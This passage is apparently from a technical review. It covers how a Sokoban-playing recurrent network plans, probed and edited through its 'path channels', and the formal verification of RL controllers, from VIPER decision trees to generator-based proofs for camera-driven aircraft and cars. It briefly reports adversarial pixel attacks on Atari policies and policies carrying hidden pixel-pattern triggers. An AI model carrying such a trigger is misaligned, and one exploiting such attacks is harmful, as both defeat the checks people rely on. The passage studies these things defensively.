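In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hardest set of levels, where greedy play fails. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the agent's steps. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves before they happened.

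### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's state at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

edited state at a square = state + probe weights for the desired answer

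An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, edits succeeded in 98.8% of levels for the agent's path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. In examples the researchers decoded afterwards, both the plan and the behaviour had changed.

They designed these levels to offer a workable alternative, which many puzzles don't. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

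### More time before the first move

The network can also improve its plan while the board stays the same. In a *thinking step*, it receives the same board again and its chosen move has no effect. The table shows the percentage of levels the network solved with no thinking steps and with six at the start, as Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2025. The medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier networks failed to solve.

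| Network | Ordinary levels | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 99.3 → 99.7 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 42.8 → 49.7 |
| DRC, one layer and one tick | 89.4 → 92.6 | 28.1 → 33.9 | 7.8 → 9.8 |
| Residual network without memory | 97.9 | 59.4 | 26.2 |

The extra thinking steps mainly prevent early mistakes. In medium levels that the DRC solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it had none. But the solve rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32.

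The 2024 study also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Most of this circling gives the network time to finish its plan. The circles mostly begin in the first five moves. The decoded plan is usually worse than average when a circle starts, and it improves faster during the circle than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with as many thinking steps as it had moves, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

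### The path channels

A probe combines many channels, so it doesn't show which of them matter. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many represent the plan directly. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box right. They counted 20 channels for box pushes, 10 for the agent's steps and 29 that combine several directions. They called these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

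To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

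Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels did so in 53.2%. The corresponding probe edits succeeded in at most 82.5% and 20.7% of cases. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Some directions have separate channels for the near and the distant future. If one box must cross a square going right and another must cross it later going down, a single arrow per square couldn't represent both pushes. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term channel once the first push is over.

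### How a filter extends a route

A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, wherever the box is on the board. Convolution is equivariant, so one small filter can apply this rule everywhere. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, a *forward* filter activates it at the next square to the right. A *backward* filter activates it at the square to the left, where the box would have been before the push.

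In a simplified example, a box stands at column 1 and a target at column 6 of an empty row. The encoder first activates "box right" at the box and at the square before the target. If every update extends both ends by one square, the channel changes as follows:

```
Column               1    2    3    4    5    6
                    box                     target

Start                1    0    0    0    1    0
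After one update     1    1    0    1    1    0
After two updates    1    1    1    1    1    0
```

The two ends of the route meet in the middle. The forward filter would also activate column 6, but the target sends a negative signal that stops the route there. Walls have a similar effect.

*Turn* filters connect different directions. A box pushed right from column 3 lands in column 4, so "box right" at column 3 can activate "box down" at column 4. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight.

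The last group of filters selects a direction at each square by making the short-term channels for different directions reduce each other's activity, so that the strongest one wins.

### One plan, pass by pass

One of the study's levels has two equally good routes from a box to a target, down and then right or right and then down. The plan forms as follows:

1. On the second tick, parts of both routes are visible near the box and the target. "Down" and "right" are about equally active at the box.
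2. Over the next few ticks, the straight filters lengthen these segments and the turn filters add the corners.
3. On the sixth tick, at the end of the computation for the second move, "down" wins at the box's square. Its filters reinforce it slightly more than those for "right", which breaks the tie.
4. By the eighth tick, the route down and then right has stabilized.

To test the choice mechanism, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active.

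The same filters can undo a bad route. In a larger level, a route that started at the target ran upwards, turned right at a wall and hit a second wall. The second wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the route and weakened it as far as an earlier junction. A different branch then grew from the junction and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Similar edits on cases from 512 levels prevented the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

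### Whether this counts as search

Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search from both ends that evaluates routes and revises them. In one example, the decoded plan first sent a box through a corridor that the box would have blocked, then switched to a longer route a few ticks later. When the researchers added a wall to a level partway through, the plan changed to avoid it.

In their 2024 study, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network calculated a value for each complete plan and chose the highest, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The path channels partly resolve the disagreement, because they show that the network represents competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism that selects one. But the strength of a route doesn't measure its expected reward.

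One experiment gave the network a choice between a route of 13 squares and one of 7. Every move reduces the reward, so the shorter route is better. When the researchers started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network thus selects the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, so the network appears to count moves.

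### How much of the network the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where activity faded as a route grew longer. They multiplied the weights of the filters that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved a family of zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, having previously failed beyond 15 by 15. Because the final layers accept only one board size, they also had to replace those layers for boards of other sizes. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop.

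The researchers call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They can't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another and back, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. Many individual filters also don't match the simple patterns above, which are clearer in averages. Four more independently trained networks with the same design developed similar path channels and extension filters. Other designs may work differently, although the 2024 study also decoded future box pushes from a residual network, with an F1 score of 84.5%.

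### From coloured squares to camera images

Perception is almost trivial in this network because the colour of a single pixel identifies what is on a square. The encoder has no rectifiers, so the researchers could merge its layers with the next one into a single filter and read that filter directly. The channels keep one position per square, but many are shifted by one or two squares relative to the board, and the researchers had to correct for this before the activity lined up with the boxes.

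The original network of Guez and colleagues had a slightly harder visual task. It received images of 80 by 80 pixels in which each square was an 8 by 8 drawing, and its encoder shrank each image to one position per square. So a DRC can learn Sokoban from pictures, but the pictures always show the same few drawings in perfect alignment.

A camera image has no such alignment. A box pushed 10 cm moves further across the image when it is close to the camera than when it is far away, and turning the camera changes the direction of that movement. A filter that shifts activity by one position can't represent the push correctly in both places. Earlier layers might turn the image into something like a map, on which later layers could extend routes as they do in Sokoban, but an auditor would first have to find that map. Boxes can also hide one another, and real objects slide and rotate by amounts that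 don't fit a grid.

Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC on full-size frames from five Atari games and matched or exceeded the best published scores on three. This shows that the design can handle richer images, but not that it forms plans from them. Guez and colleagues left open whether the approach would work in environments of real-world complexity. Training the same network on Sokoban boards filmed at an angle would be a useful intermediate test. The rules and correct routes would stay the same, so any loss of readable path channels would come from the change in the images.

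## Proving a controller safe: coordinates against camera images

A policy that passes a thousand tests can still fail the next one. The goal of *formal verification* is to prove mathematically that a property holds in every case within a defined set. Researchers have produced such proofs for controllers that receive coordinates and, more recently, for some that receive images. The proofs for image-based controllers require an extra assumption about which images the camera can produce.

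### A decision tree for a simple Pong

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the method that Delfosse and colleagues later used to turn their Pong agent into a readable tree. It starts with a trained neural network, the *oracle*, and trains a decision tree to imitate it:

1. Let the oracle play, and record each situation with the action it chose.
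2. Draw a training sample from these records, favouring situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a decision tree on the sample.
4. Let the tree play. Label the situations it gets into with the oracle's actions, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the best tree.

Step 4 adds situations that never came up in the oracle's own games. The weights in step 2 are

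weight of a situation = value of the situation − Q of the worst action

If the oracle's predicted return is 0.9 and the worst action would earn 0.8, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action would earn −1, the weight is 1.9, so the situation is 19 times as likely to enter the sample. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

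Bastani and colleagues then proved a property of a tree that plays a toy version of Pong. The paddle moves along the bottom of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. Five numbers describe the state of the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The oracle had a perfect average score over 50 games, and the extracted tree also played perfectly. The tree has 31 nodes, of which 15 are comparisons and 16 are actions.

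The tree should never let the ball past the paddle. To avoid reasoning about an endless game, Bastani and colleagues used a statement that can be applied again and again: a ball that starts in the top half of the field returns to the top half within 40 steps. As a formula, this is

(M₁ and M₂ and … and M₄₀) and T₀ ⇒ (T₁ or T₂ or … or T₄₀)

Mₜ means that the situation at step t follows from the one before it, given the rules of the game and the tree's action. Tₜ means that the ball is in the top half at step t. The slowest ball allowed moves one unit vertically per step, so it needs 40 steps to travel down the field and back up.

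This formula is built from linear inequalities, such as "the ball's height is at least 10". A program called Z3 can search for numbers that make such a formula false. It found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball if the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The 50 perfect games had not revealed this problem.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a comparison at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in these situations, and the other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that either repair eliminates all counterexamples. Each check took less than five seconds.

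The proof applies to the tree, not to the network it imitates. The network didn't fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would fail on others. They also couldn't prove that their Atari Pong tree never loses, because they had no equations for how the Atari game behaves. That tree imitates a DQN that takes the whole screen as input, but the tree's inputs describe only the ball and its own paddle, so it can't follow the opponent's paddle.

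A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, arguing that a person can't work through a very deep tree in their head, even though they can list the comparisons that led to any one action.

### Why this proof doesn't carry over to pixels

Each of the 28,224 numbers that the 2015 Atari network receives has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible inputs is

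256^28,224 ≈ 10^67,970

Nearly all possible inputs look like static. The console's 128 bytes of memory can hold about 10^308 different combinations of values, so a game can draw at most that many screens, or about 10^1,233 stacks of four.

The number of possible situations doesn't by itself prevent a proof. Toy Pong has infinitely many, since its five numbers vary continuously, but Z3 could handle them because a few inequalities describe whole sets of situations at once. With pixels, no short formula includes every screen where the ball is in the top half and excludes static with a bright dot in it.

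Safety rules are about positions. A car must stop before the obstacle, and an aircraft must stay on the runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives an example of a position expressed as a set of images, "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Whether an image belongs to this set depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and nobody has a precise definition that covers all of these. A proof also has to follow the controller over many steps, which requires a way to calculate the next image from the next position.

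### What robustness to small changes proves

*Local robustness* is a property that can be stated directly in pixels:

action(image + change) = action(image), for every change up to a given size

Interest in this property grew because policies proved easy to mislead. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that small, deliberately chosen pixel changes sharply lowered scores in four Atari games, for policies trained with any of three algorithms. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) allowed each pixel to change by at most one step on the 256-level brightness scale. A DQN's average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

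Calculating with ranges of pixel values can prove robustness, which testing many individual changes can't do. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early method of this kind, CARRL, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer to find the lowest value each Q estimate could take. Suppose pixel a is 0.6, pixel b is 0.2, and each may change by 0.1. If the Q estimate for "up" exceeds the one for "down" by 2a − b, the margin is normally 1.0 and at worst 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. Because the margin stays positive, no allowed change can alter the action.

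In deep networks the ranges become too wide, because the calculation ignores which numbers change together. For example, if two units always output the same number, their difference is always 0. But if that number can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. A policy that fails such a check may therefore still be robust.

Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of robust DQN. They trained the first against simulated attacks and the second using mathematical bounds like those above. Both kept their score of 21 when attacked in Pong, but the researchers could certify none of the first agent's actions there and all of the second's. Even so, they could not guarantee a total reward for most of their tasks.

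Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify a smoothed version of a policy instead. They add random noise to an image many times and average the resulting Q estimates. These averages change only gradually with the image, so the gap between the best two actions gives a safe distance:

certified radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(best Q) − Φ⁻¹(second-best Q))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, the Q estimates are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and Q estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the radius is 0.05 × 0.253 = 0.013, which covers a change of about three brightness steps in one pixel. The guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

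Certified robustness in Pong varied from moment to moment, in a pattern that repeated during play. Wu and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on the total reward under attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) introduced a training method that raises the guaranteed average return, and applied it to Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist.

A locally robust network can still choose the wrong action. A network that always chose "up" would be perfectly robust. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle could be certified in every frame, since a single brightness step (1/255) doesn't hide the paddle. The certificates also don't cover the ball's next position, because when a bright ball moves one pixel, some pixels change by most of the brightness range. New backgrounds, new camera angles and deliberately planted triggers are further outside the certified distance. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*,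 describe policies with such triggers, which behave normally until a particular pixel pattern appears.

Policies that receive named measurements instead of pixels can be misled too. Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the body measurements given to a policy controlling a simulated one-legged hopper. The policy's average reward fell from 3,168 to 733 under the strongest attack, but only to 2,915 when the errors were random.

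VIPER's proofs are fast largely because its policy is a decision tree. A neural network can be slow to check even with named inputs. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change in five Pong situations before the action changed. This took under three seconds per situation for their 769-node tree. For a neural network with the same seven inputs, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

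### A generator in place of the runway camera

To prove something about positions from images, researchers need a substitute for the camera that they can analyse. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built one for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies a grey image, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed formula sets the steering:

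steering angle = −0.74 × distance − 0.44 × heading error

The network learned to estimate these two quantities and was not trained by reward, so it is not the kind of policy that the Atari agents learned. But images pose the same difficulty for a proof about it.

Katz and colleagues trained a *generative adversarial network* on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. One network, the generator, produces images while a second learns to tell them from the originals, and training the two against each other improves both. The generator receives the distance, the heading error and two numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

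They then connected the generator's output to the input of the estimating network, so the combined network takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels. The set of all images in which the aircraft is 3 metres off the centre line and points straight ahead can then be described as a distance of 3, a heading error of 0, and a value between −0.8 and 0.8 for each of the two extra numbers.

The proof works as follows:

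1. Divide all distances and headings into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate bounds on the steering angle over all the images that the generator can produce there.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat from those cells.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the runway's edge where the aircraft points outwards, and in many of these it probably has no time to turn.

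These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. They also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the original limits.

Katz and colleagues checked the generator by calculating the distance from each training image to the closest image it could produce. The two were usually similar but not identical, and even a small difference may matter because tiny changes can easily mislead some networks. They propose combining their proof with an analysis of local robustness. A robustness certificate that covered the distance between the two images would extend the proof to the training images themselves.

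### Braking before an obstacle

Cai and colleagues made the taxiing proof more precise by analysing two steps at once instead of rounding to whole cells after each step. The older method's final region near the centre line was 175% larger than theirs. They then studied a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a second, trained by reward, sets the brakes 20 times a second.

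They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one step at a time, they couldn't prove a single cell safe, even for a car that was far away and almost stationary. Such a car moves much less than a cell's width in one 0.05-second step, but rounding lets it advance a whole cell at every step, until a collision seems possible. When they analysed three steps at once, they proved 2,669 cells safe.

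Rounding was less of a problem when the controller made braking decisions 5 times per second instead of 20. The slower controller was much easier to verify, as the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. It also performed slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells found in simulations.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells at the original rate. Their procedure first runs simulations to find collisions. For the other cells, it calculates forwards from the starting position and backwards from a collision, and tries to prove that the two sets of states don't overlap.

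| Analysis | Images | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, same generator | grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, new generator | colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

An "unsafe" cell contains at least one start that leads to a collision, but other starts in it may be safe. The complete grey analysis took 1,043 hours on H100 GPUs for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. In the colour analysis, the researchers had not yet examined 1,822 of the undecided cells.

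The new generator replaces the extra numbers, which have no clear meaning, with the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. An auditor can therefore tell which conditions the proof covers. The new generator's images also resembled unseen simulator frames more closely, with a structural similarity of 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.489 for the older colour generator.

The colour analysis used a convolutional network to estimate distance, because networks with attention layers are harder to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with a large attention network. But the attention network was more accurate, with distance estimates off by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

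*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verified convolutional policies trained by reinforcement learning to turn 96 by 96 images directly into actions. Of the verified controllers, these are the most similar to the pixel-based policies in the earlier cases, but they are tiny, with two convolutional layers, the first with four channels and the second with one. Within a fixed computing time, the analysis left 1% of the starting region undecided for a car climbing a hill, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a pole balanced on a cart and 56% for a braking car. Each proof covers only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the pole.

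Images were the main source of imprecision, even in these simple scenes. The image generator and the policy network together caused 67% to 78% of the excess width in the calculated ranges, on average across the four tasks, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

Geng and colleagues left out the extra numbers, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. This makes the ranges much narrower. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator ignores the variation, such as changes in lighting, that makes real cameras difficult. Both teams trained their generators on simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

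### When a detector supplies the coordinates

Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable for a safety-critical system to use named quantities, since most proofs need equations of motion in those terms. The usual objection is that this only moves the problem to the detector. If a camera supplies the ball's position, a convolutional network probably has to find the ball, and nobody can define all the images in which it should do so. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) distinguishes research that verifies a controller on estimated quantities, whatever their source, from research that includes the vision system. Proofs of the first kind don't cover errors in those estimates.

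The taxiing aircraft illustrates this reply. Its steering formula is a feature-based policy with two inputs, simple enough to check by hand, and nearly all the work went into the network that supplies those inputs.

Separating the detector from the controller still helps, because engineers can check each one on its own. They can try to prove that the controller is safe as long as every estimate is within, say, half a metre of the true distance, and then measure how often the detector meets that limit. The second step is still a test rather than a proof, and an average error of 0.17 metres doesn't rule out a rare error of 5 metres. But engineers can compare each estimate with the true distance, which they can't do with a policy that turns images directly into actions.

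The reply is weaker for sensors that need no camera, such as those in a robot arm's joints. But these sensors also have errors, and the attacks on the hopper show how much damage small errors can do in the worst case.
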